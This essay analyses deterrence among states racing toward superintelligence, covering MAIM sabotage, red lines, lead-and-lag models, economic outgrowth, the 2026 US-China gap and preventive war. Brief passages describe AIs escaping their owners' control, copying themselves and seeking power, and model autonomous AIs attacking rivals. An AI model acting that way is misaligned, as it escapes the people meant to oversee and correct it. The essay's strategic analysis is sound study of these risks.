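A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold expects the United States and China to misjudge each other's progress. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before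 spies can report them. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced models, which gives foreign agencies a lot to watch. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its technology.

A government might mistakenly attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, or it might overlook a new kind of model and lose the race. If a government reviews the evidence every three months, and each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding an emergency, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years is 64%. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each think they had a good chance of winning and go to war.

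Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of the race itself. Frightened states would attack too early even without MAIM, they argue, and MAIM at least offers them inspections, regular talks and small first steps. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the race would be calm without MAIM, but a weaker one to Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who warned in 2025 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They worry that a standing threat to attack would itself make governments read ambiguous evidence with something close to paranoia.

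In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that the proposal for inspections is circular. States would use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To avoid this, they might have to threaten ordinary AI services or other industries, which looks more like blackmail than self-defence.

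### A red line that may come too late

Governments with good information would still have to decide when to act. Abecassis objects that fully automated AI research is about the latest threshold anyone could choose. A company could take the systems that write its ordinary software and move them to AI research with little warning. If the intelligence explosion then took only days or weeks, rivals would have no time to respond.

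The threshold for sabotage is also unclear. A laboratory might let AI do 60% of its research, then 70%, then 80%, without ever giving rivals a clear reason to attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Even an intelligence explosion may have no clear starting date. By October 2026, coding agents had become so important in AI engineering that, according to Rendall and colleagues, its early stages had arguably begun.

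Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, long enough to disrupt a project. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems interested in testing how destructive it would have to be. If drawing the line at automated research turned out to be too late, inspections would help states enforce an earlier one.

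Vague threats would probably deter cyberattacks better than they would deter AI research. If hackers cut off the power to Chicago, everyone would know that something serious had happened, even if nobody had defined "serious" beforehand. But if a laboratory automated a few more tasks, even its own government might not notice.

Abecassis would rather draw the line at the factories that make advanced chips, or at the concentration of computing power in large data centres, both of which are easier to monitor. But a line that early would prevent advanced AI altogether, and the world would lose its benefits. If the line held, there would be no superintelligent states to keep in balance.

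### Whether states would attack

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that sabotage would be reliable or that governments would dare to try it. A state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the work elsewhere, and it might spread a new model's training over many sites or hide it underground. Abecassis notes that if somebody tampers with a model, developers can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 reply to MAIM, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

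An attack could also start a war that nobody wanted. The United States suggested in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A conventional missile strike could be worse because, as Delaney points out, the Americans might be unable to tell a Chinese long-range missile with an ordinary warhead from a nuclear one. China's leaders might prefer an uncertain risk of American domination to an immediate risk of nuclear war. They might also fail to see how much was at stake until it was too late.

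Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics underestimate how fragile AI projects are. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that a state in a race can hardly spare. The risk of sabotage can also deter a state that couldn't identify the saboteur. Norms about what governments would dare to do could change, as they did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. There is already some sign of this, as Mark Beall said in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that ideas such as bombing data centres were taking hold in capitals around the world, though he called such discussion irresponsible.

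Hendrycks and Khoja's reply argues more convincingly that AI projects are fragile than that governments would dare to sabotage them. It cites vague American nuclear threats as proof that such threats can deter, but they would also deter a state that wanted to sabotage American AI. A government might still try a small, deniable attack, but attacks of that kind are the least likely to stop a determined rival's project.

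### Why a threatened state might race anyway

A state might fail to deter its rivals even if it could reliably sabotage their AI programmes. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a threatened state loses its programme whether it gives in or defies the threat and is sabotaged. It therefore has little to lose by continuing and hoping to avoid sabotage.

The two losses aren't quite equal, because a state that defies the threat also wastes its further spending. This hardly matters if the prize is large enough. Suppose finishing a project costs 10 and being first to superintelligence is worth 1,000. Continuing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 1%, so sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time to make stopping the better choice. A saboteur that couldn't achieve this would have to threaten something beyond the project, such as the rival's wider economy or its armed forces.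 Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the actor regret it even if it succeeds. Punishment tends to carry more risk of escalation, as Abecassis notes, but MAIM may need it.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this point. They argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state that refused to stop, because the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less risky methods than an intelligence recursion, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. They still don't believe that a state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

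Sabotage could plausibly slow rival AI projects. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China have often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects have continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which even missile strikes halted AI development, though the sample is small. Slowing everyone down could be valuable if it gave researchers time to work out how to control a superintelligence, but it would not by itself prevent one state from building one first.

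A Chinese threat to sabotage American AI would be more persuasive if China also promised to limit its own AI. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept such limits in exchange for an American slowdown. If the United States stopped, the two countries would then stay roughly balanced, so it would have much less reason to gamble on finishing first.

### Protecting AI instead

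Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on the knowledge that neither superpower could get away with a first strike. MAIM instead makes the threat of a first strike permanent. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse, hide, harden and duplicate its own AI systems. If one attacked anyway, the other would still have many ways to retaliate.

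*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI systems more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leading state that signals it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival then decides whether to attack before the leader gains that advantage. This signal would not reassure many rivals if the leader could break its promise without consequence.

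These proposals fit a slow race better than a fast one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no government has one moment in which to seize control. If that is wrong and the leader suddenly pulls away, its hardened data centres will protect a bid for dominance as well as they would a peaceful project. Rivals might then have no way to stop the leader short of a major war.

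Domestic politics also favours protecting AI from sabotage. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the US president to designate AI as critical infrastructure because of threats such as data poisoning and supply-chain tampering (ARI 2026). A government that protects its data centres like its power grid is unlikely to leave them vulnerable just to reassure China.

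### Once several states have superintelligence

If the United States and China had each controlled a superintelligence for ten years, with each system running on machines at hundreds of protected sites, both governments would still fear falling far behind. If one began a new burst of self-improvement in its AI, the other would therefore have much the same reason to sabotage it as before.

The red line would have to change, because any state with a superintelligence can automate AI research and has probably done so already. Rivals could try to limit total computing power or the speed of improvement, but a state might improve its AI through better algorithms on machines it already had, without any new construction for satellites to detect. Chip factories and power stations might still be visible, so Abecassis's idea of watching hardware would suit this situation better than a red line at automated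 research, at least until a superintelligence found a way to make good chips in small, hidden plants.

Sabotage could no longer prevent superintelligence from existing. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, so destroying one data centre would leave any copies elsewhere intact. An attack could still reduce the computing power available to run and improve the model, though how much this mattered would depend on how quickly the victim could rebuild.

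Suppose an attack destroyed 90% of a state's computing power. If the state could double what was left every year, it would need about three years and four months to recover. If its superintelligence ran factories that doubled its computing power every month, recovery would take a little over three months. Recovering from an attack that destroyed only 11%, the share that Abecassis gives for Stuxnet, would take two months at the yearly rate and about five days at the monthly rate. Unlike a state attempting a disarming nuclear strike, a saboteur can miss many targets and still gain something, but it gains only time, and it gains less against a state that rebuilds faster.

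The defender's superintelligence would move work between sites while the attacker's looked for new ways to break in. Mazarr and the other RAND analysts warned that the first state to reach superintelligence could block any attack on it, but that warning applies to a state that is alone in having it. Between equals, neither side could be sure whether an attack would succeed. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, a post on the engineer Eric Drexler's blog, suggests that a conflict between AI-armed sides might involve weapons and tactics unknown today, so a current advantage would offer little assurance. This uncertainty would discourage attacks, but it would also weaken MAIM, because the threat has to convince a rival that its project would fail.

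Theft may hold up better than destruction as a form of sabotage once both rivals have superintelligence. One defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap. A state that stole an improved superintelligence could catch up almost at once, without bombing anything, if it had enough computers to run it. But it would need to be very sure whose orders the stolen system would follow.

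A false claim of sabotage might also work. Delaney suggests that during the race China could plant malicious code in American models, or merely say that it had, to make the United States afraid to use them for sensitive work. The same claim could do more harm once a superintelligence was directing an army. The superintelligence's owner might search it for years and still not be certain that it contained no malicious code.

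Open sabotage would be far more dangerous once both nations had superintelligence than during the race to build it. A half-trained model runs nothing important, so if it is attacked, its owner loses mainly time and money. A mature superintelligence might be running the power grid and air defences and guarding the nuclear command system. If it suddenly failed, its owner could easily think a disarming first strike had begun. A damaged system might also keep working but stop obeying its owner, and it would then be a danger to the saboteur's country too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) expresses doubt that threats could influence an uncontrolled AI that could copy itself and secure its own energy and computing power.

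This is why governments would not follow the advice to leave AI projects vulnerable once the race was over. A government might accept some risk to a research project, but it would hardly accept the same risk to a system that helps keep its nuclear deterrent working. Its rivals would also have some reason to want that system protected, since a state that expects to lose its superintelligence in the first hour of a war may be tempted to start the war itself.

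If both sides' systems were well protected, deterrence would look more like Mazarr's version than MAIM. A state that attacked its rival's superintelligence would have to expect retaliation. But the threat of retaliation doesn't obviously deter a state from getting ahead without attacking anyone. It could improve its AI behind strong defences for years, until it was too powerful to resist. MAIM tries to prevent this mainly through the threat of sabotage, which strong defences would remove.

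States might preserve some of this deterrent by separating the superintelligences they rely on from the projects that build their successors. They could protect the systems in use as well as they liked, but agree to train successors only at remote, open sites that rivals could inspect and, if necessary, disable. The agreement would do little if a state could secretly train a successor on its protected machines, which would probably be its best computers.

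## How large a lead would end the balance

A state that secretly trained a better superintelligence would still need time to disarm or overwhelm its rivals with it, and they might catch up or protect themselves in the meantime. The lead it needs therefore depends on how fast it can attack and how fast they can defend themselves.

### Attack, defence and lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this problem in their draft essay *The Polarity Problem*. In their Lag-Attack-Defence model, two AIs go through the same takeoff, a period that ends when an AI is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The follower starts its takeoff some time after the leader, and this delay is the lag. The leader then needs time to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently remove the follower's power, while the follower needs time to prepare a defence. Only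 one power is left if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

The length of the takeoff makes no difference, because both AIs spend equally long on it.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, and count the days from the end of the leader's takeoff. If the follower lags by five days, it is safe by day 25 and both powers survive. If it lags by 90 days, the leader wins on day 30, because the follower cannot be safe before day 110. The longest lag the follower can survive is the attack time minus the defence time, which here is ten days. If defence takes longer than attack, the follower loses even with no lag.

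A given lag becomes more dangerous when attack and defence both speed up. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack takes 100 days, defence takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, so its defence is ready one day too late. If scarce resources made attack and defence each take 50% longer, the same follower's defence would be ready 24 days before the attack. Superintelligence would probably shorten both times instead. If it cut a 30-day attack to three days and a 20-day defence to two, the longest survivable lag would fall from ten days to one.

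Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that the leader would win. If the lag is months while attack and defence take days, their illustrative probabilities imply at least a 92% chance that one power would end up dominant. They also suspect that attack is quicker than defence, at least in computer security when neither side has invested much. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of fixing the flaw the attacker found. But a defender that finds and fixes all 100 is safe however hard the attacker looks. Superintelligences might be able to search that thoroughly, so we may not be able to learn much about them from today's computer security.

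### From autonomous AIs to states

The model is about autonomous AIs that seek power, not states that direct controlled superintelligences. Its simplest version has only two AIs, and both know which is ahead. The leader always attacks and the follower always defends. An attack works whenever the target is unprepared, and only then. The two AIs choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and they cannot bargain.

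Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader weigh the consequences before it attacks. If it has a probability *p* of winning, it attacks when

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *N*,

where *V* is the value of victory, *F* of a failed attack and *N* of leaving the follower alone. Suppose victory is worth 100, peace 60 and failure 50, because a failed attack costs little more than effort and lost trade. The leader attacks if its chance of winning is above 20%. A state whose cities would burn after a failed attack might put failure at −1,000, and it would then need a chance above 96%. So the model makes attack look more attractive than it would be among nuclear-armed states, provided that their nuclear forces could still retaliate.

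Letting either AI choose between attack and defence changes little. The follower's attack would succeed only if its lag plus its attack time were shorter than the leader's defence time. Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more, and it favours defence, because an AI that prepares an attack while behind may be attacked first and have no defence. Adding competitors also favours defence in the model, since an attacker has to beat all of them.

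Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would be safer if several powers survived, so they suggest keeping each AI uncertain about its rivals' abilities. This is nearly the opposite of the inspections that MAIM relies on, and they note that it depends on the assumption that the AIs cannot bargain. Governments can bargain, and a government that knows its rival's real strength is less likely to go to war by mistake.

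States that already had superintelligence would also have had time to prepare defences, so a single race between attacker and defender doesn't describe their situation well. But a new weapon could start another race. Suppose one state finds a way to track submarines and needs 36 months to build enough sensors. If its rival learns of the method after 12 months and needs another 12 to make its submarines undetectable again, the balance survives. If the new weapon is instead malicious code that its owner can use within a week, a rival that learns of it after 12 months is far too late to prevent an attack. A lead in software is therefore more worrying than an equally long lead in anything a state has to build.

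### The same lag when growth is faster

In the simple model, it doesn't matter how much stronger the leader has become by the time it attacks. Bostrom argued in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it would matter a great deal. In his example, an AI that has reached human level takes nine months to start doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have strong superintelligence three months before its competitor's AI started doing most of the work of improving itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that the speed and shape of the takeoff would matter if an attack's chance of success depended on relative strength.

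Relative strength is easy to calculate if both sides follow the same path of steady growth:

ratio of leader to follower = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 8 | 512 |

A six-month lead is a modest advantage if doubling takes a year and an enormous one if it takes a month. If growth later slowed to one doubling every ten years, the same lead would be an advantage of less than 4%.

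The quantity that doubles could be computing power, the number of drones or factory output. Intelligence has no such unit, and 64 times as much computing power may not make plans 64 times as good. A large ratio may not decide a conflict either, since nuclear weapons can protect a state from a much stronger one.

Faster science could overtake an arsenal that takes decades to build. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By the time the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. At that speed, a six-month lead in sensor research would equal five years of work at today's pace.

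### Outgrowing everyone else

A state might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone if its economy could grow until every rival was insignificant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this route. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies stays the same. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can use its output to make more AI workers, which produce more output, so growth may speed up. The essay acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

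Forethought uses the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

in which *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* sets the pace. Each country's growth rate rises with its output, so the larger one pulls away. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output, the other starts with 40%, and they neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so at best it describes a limited period.

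In this model, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, so if it cut itself off, the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Together, the United States and its allies already have more than half. AI could also take the United States past half alone. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to 73%.

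Outgrowing the rest of the world without trading with it would be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to recreate the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML builds. Forethought suggests that a country might accept this if its economy was doubling every few weeks or months, since it would soon recover the loss. The country could also withdraw from trade gradually.

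Copying is a more serious obstacle. Followers can buy one of the leader's robots and take it apart instead of inventing their own. American companies would also have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories are. An American superintelligence might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation there. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a group of allies that extended today's controls on chip exports.

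Members of such a group might hesitate because a majority of them could later outgrow the rest. If 51 equal partners outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the remaining 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology might hold the group together, and a single country would have a government to stop it from splitting.

Outgrowth could take months or decades, depending on how fast machines can build more machines. If $1 trillion of factories and robots doubled every month, they would pass the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world within nine months. If they doubled every year, this would take almost nine years, even if the rest of the world didn't grow. Forethought estimates that doubling would take about one year just after AGI, though it now considers faster doubling more plausible after an intelligence explosion.

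A country that outgrew a nuclear-armed rival would still face its bombs, but with 98% of world output it could afford enormous missile shields and sensor networks that would be impractical for a country no richer than its rival. Its rivals would have years to see this coming and might fight before it was too late. Space could make the lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system.

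### What narrows a lead

A leader can stay the same number of months ahead and still lose most of its advantage if progress gets harder. Suppose each nation's ability grows with the square of the time since it started. A leader that started six months before its rival would be four times as capable one year after starting, 23% more capable after five years and 2% more capable after 50. Today's AI shows some signs of diminishing returns. Each equal improvement in a language model's predictions requires multiplying the computing power used, and progress in recent years has been fairly steady while spending and staff have grown rapidly. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might find much better methods.

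Physical limits also give followers time. If it takes four months to train a new model, a six-month lead amounts to only one and a half generations. Chips, power stations and factories take even longer to build. A leader with better software may therefore have to use cyberattacks to gain a decisive advantage before its rivals catch up, since winning political influence or buying up the world's computers would probably take too long. A superintelligence might avoid some of the training delay by learning continuously or by improving the software tools around its model.

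Theft would close a gap quickly, but the follower may not need to steal. Competitors learn that something is possible when the leader publishes a result, and they can train on the answers of a model if the leader sells access to it. Several followers could also pool their work against a leader that none of them could match alone.

### What widens it

An intelligence explosion would reverse many of these forces, because the leader would improve faster the further ahead it was. RAND has simulated both this and a slower process, in which the leader sells its AI widely and invests the profits in further progress.

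Secrets would also be easier to keep. Foreign spies can try to recruit any of the thousands of human researchers at a large laboratory, but if AIs did the research, very few people would need to know anything important. The leader's superintelligence could close security holes faster than a weaker one could find them. So followers may find it harder to keep up than companies did in the 2020s, when they copied each other.

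Computing power matters more when the researchers are machines. If two countries have equally good AI researchers but one has ten times as many chips, that country can run ten times as many researchers. It wouldn't make ten times as much progress, since some of the work would overlap and experiments take time, but the country with fewer chips would find it hard to keep up for long. One of the main uncertainties Pruet and colleagues list is whether computing power will become a decisive national resource.

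The forces that widen a lead seem most dangerous early on, while improvements are large and rivals have few defences. If several superintelligences matured and improvement slowed, rivals would have time to catch up by copying the leader. But another burst of progress could come after 50 quiet years, and only one state might have enough spare computing power to exploit it.

### The United States and China in late 2026

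Neither the United States nor China has a superintelligence, so the current gap between them is only a gap in the race to build one, but it affects what kind of balance could follow. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. With a seven-month lead, the leader's models would be about 1.5 times as capable if ability doubled every year, and 128 times as capable if it doubled every month.

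Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7% on Arena, a ranking of model quality, according to a Stanford report quoted by Futurism. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues at the Rhodium Group judge Chinese models to be at parity with those of the G7 and its partners. Companies release models weeks or months apart, so the apparent lag depends on whether an analyst compares a Chinese model with the American model just above or just below it, as *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains.

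The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of the site's cooling equipment and estimates of chip sales to put its capacity as equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

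Two sites can't represent two countries, but chip production also suggests a large American lead. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. Electricity isn't the main obstacle for China. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, a much smaller gap than the one in AI chips. China's rapid construction of power plants could help it catch up, as Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, but only if it has enough good chips to use that power.

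China has stayed so close with so few chips partly by using American technology. Its companies have smuggled Nvidia chips, rented them in other countries and trained models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting, and the leading American laboratories had already tightened their defences against distillation. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the gap of three to six months could grow to nine months if distillation became impossible, according to *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

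If copying explains much of why China is so close behind, the gap may be wider than seven months once AIs do most AI research in secret. The shortage of chips would then limit how many AI researchers China could run. But the restrictions give China a strong reason to make its own chips, and a chip lead that matters in 2028 might be gone by 2045.

Better AI also does little for a country that can't put it to use. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes ways AGI could weaken either the United States or China as well as strengthen it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast with their jaw wired shut. China may be pursuing a different goal from America's, since its policymakers, according to Brookings, aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care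 and other fields rather than to reach AGI. If America had the better designs and China had the factories to build them, perhaps neither could use its lead to control the other.

### Keeping a lead on purpose

Some writers prefer a wide lead for one side to a balance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies should stay well ahead of China. He thought a lead of a year or two would give them time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or two would force them to rush.

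In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead, take risks that American companies avoid, and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

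The debate coach Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but asks what it should lead in. Better test scores don't produce drones, and a lead may disappear within a month. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, which warns that advanced AI might escape human control yet assumes that China's AI would obey China. An overwhelming American lead might also prompt Beijing to attack while it still could.

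Amodei could reply that an uncontrolled Chinese AI would be dangerous too. But Bauschard's warning about the closing window is harder to answer, because a lead that gives its owner time for safety work can also threaten its rival. If ability doubles yearly, a six-month lead makes its owner only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles monthly, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable, and the rival has to trust the leader to use the six months for safety.

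A leader that spent its whole lead on safety would let its rival catch up. It might have a safer superintelligence, but it would also be in the balance of power that the lead was supposed to make unnecessary. If it kept the lead instead, it would gain no extra time for safety work. Slowing progress on both sides would ease this tradeoff, because each could spend more months on safety without the other falling hopelessly behind.

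## Why a state might strike first

A state that is falling behind can attack while it still has a good chance of winning, rather than wait to see what the leader does with its advantage. This would be a preventive war, which a government starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later. A state launches a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, because it believes the other side is about to attack. Either could end a balance among states with superintelligence, even if none of them could be sure of disarming another.

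### Why war is puzzling

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two rational governments should prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such a deal exists under very broad conditions.

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney illustrates this with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, in a dispute over land worth 100. Strongland would win a war 80% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. Strongland can therefore expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, and Weakville can expect 20 − 10 = 10. If Weakville hands over land worth between 70 and 90, both do better than they would by fighting. The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two sides' combined costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

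Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. One is private information. Suppose two equally matched states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of the 100 can give both that much. Comparing their forces may not correct this, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same aircraft over a parade several times to make its air force look larger. If each state would lose 30 by fighting instead of 10, each would expect only 40 from war, and they could agree despite their overconfidence.

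The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side can't bind itself to keep the deal once it grows stronger. The political scientist Robert Powell also treats disputes over a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site, as commitment problems. Governments could avoid a war over such a prize by drawing lots for it, if they trusted the loser to accept the result.

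### A promise the stronger side will not keep

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. A state that is about to become stronger can promise to keep treating its rival generously, but if the shift is large and fast enough, the stronger state will want to break that promise afterwards. The declining state foresees this and attacks before its position weakens.

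Powell's condition for war, in simplified form, is

discounted loss from the shift > extra that the rival can concede today + cost of war.

Suppose the disputed land is worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years, after discounting for delay. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance next year. If A fights now, it expects 70 minus the cost of the war. If it waits, State B can give it at most this year's 10. Next year B will divide the land according to the new balance of strength, which leaves A with 30% of 90, or 27. Waiting is therefore worth at most 37, and A should attack if the war would cost it less than 33.

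The same numbers fit the formula. The shift would take 40% of 90, or 36, from A. A's fair share of this year's 10 is already 7, so B can offer A only 3 more.

| | Loss from the shift | Extra concession today | Cost of war | Does A attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declines within a year, conventional war | 36 | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| A declines over ten years, conventional war | 3.6 in each year | 3 or more in each year | 10 | No |
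| A declines within a year, nuclear war | 36 | 3 | 1,000 | No |

If power shifts slowly from A to B, A ends up just as weak as it would after a fast shift, but B can compensate it a little at a time, without ever having to promise anything beyond the next year. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size, and the risk of a first strike is higher when states' relative strength depends on a technology that might improve very quickly.

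No loss of land could justify a war in which A was certain to lose 1,000. But A might think it could attack without starting a nuclear war. If A loses 10 in a conventional war and another 1,000 if the war turns nuclear, it should attack only if it thinks the chance of nuclear war is below 2.3%. Even poor nuclear forces would probably deter an attack over stakes this small.

### A preventive war over superintelligence

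A state could lose far more than land in a contest over superintelligence. Delaney thinks there is more than a 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it developed superintelligence alone. Its rivals wouldn't object if they could be sure that it would share the wealth and leave them in peace. But while a country that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and allies, nobody could punish a country with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its promises. Its rivals might therefore have a selfish reason to go to war before it finished developing superintelligence.

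Readers of the essay disagreed with this estimate. One, who had spent some time on the question, put the chance below 10%, mainly because completely undermining a nuclear deterrent would be so hard. Another expected a superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, so foreign governments would react as they did to the spread of computers through armies rather than to the first nuclear missiles.

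The case for attacking depends heavily on how likely the rival is to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose a government counts nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 and living at its rival's mercy as a loss of 500, and believes that a conventional attack would certainly stop the rival at a loss of 10. If the rival has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, the expected loss from waiting is 250, and attacking is worthwhile as long as the chance that it leads to nuclear war is below 24%. If the rival's chance is 10%, the expected loss from waiting is 50, and attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of nuclear war is below 4%. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the rival, the 24% threshold would fall to under 12%.

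Delaney's argument applies to the race for superintelligence, when one state is about to have it and the others have nothing like it. Once several states have their own, each can expect its system to give it some protection. The commitment problem returns whenever one of them begins to gain a lead. It should be mild while all their systems improve slowly, as in the ten-year case, and severe during a burst of progress that could change the balance within months.

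The leading state may also want to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage. A leading state whose rivals are catching up is a declining power in Powell's sense, even though it is still the strongest, so the danger could be as great when the gap is narrowing as when it is widening.

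A could believe B's promise if B couldn't break it later, and AI might eventually make such binding promises possible. Until then, B can reassure A only by giving up part of its advantage, for example by sharing the improvement or growing more slowly.

### Fear of being attacked first

Two states might go to war even if neither expected to decline. Schelling (1960) gives the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

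Suppose a state that strikes first suffers a loss of *a*, because some of the enemy's forces survive to retaliate, and a state that is struck first suffers a larger loss of *b*. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. With a probability *q* that the enemy will attack, waiting costs *qb* on average, so the state should strike first when

*q* > *a*/*b*.

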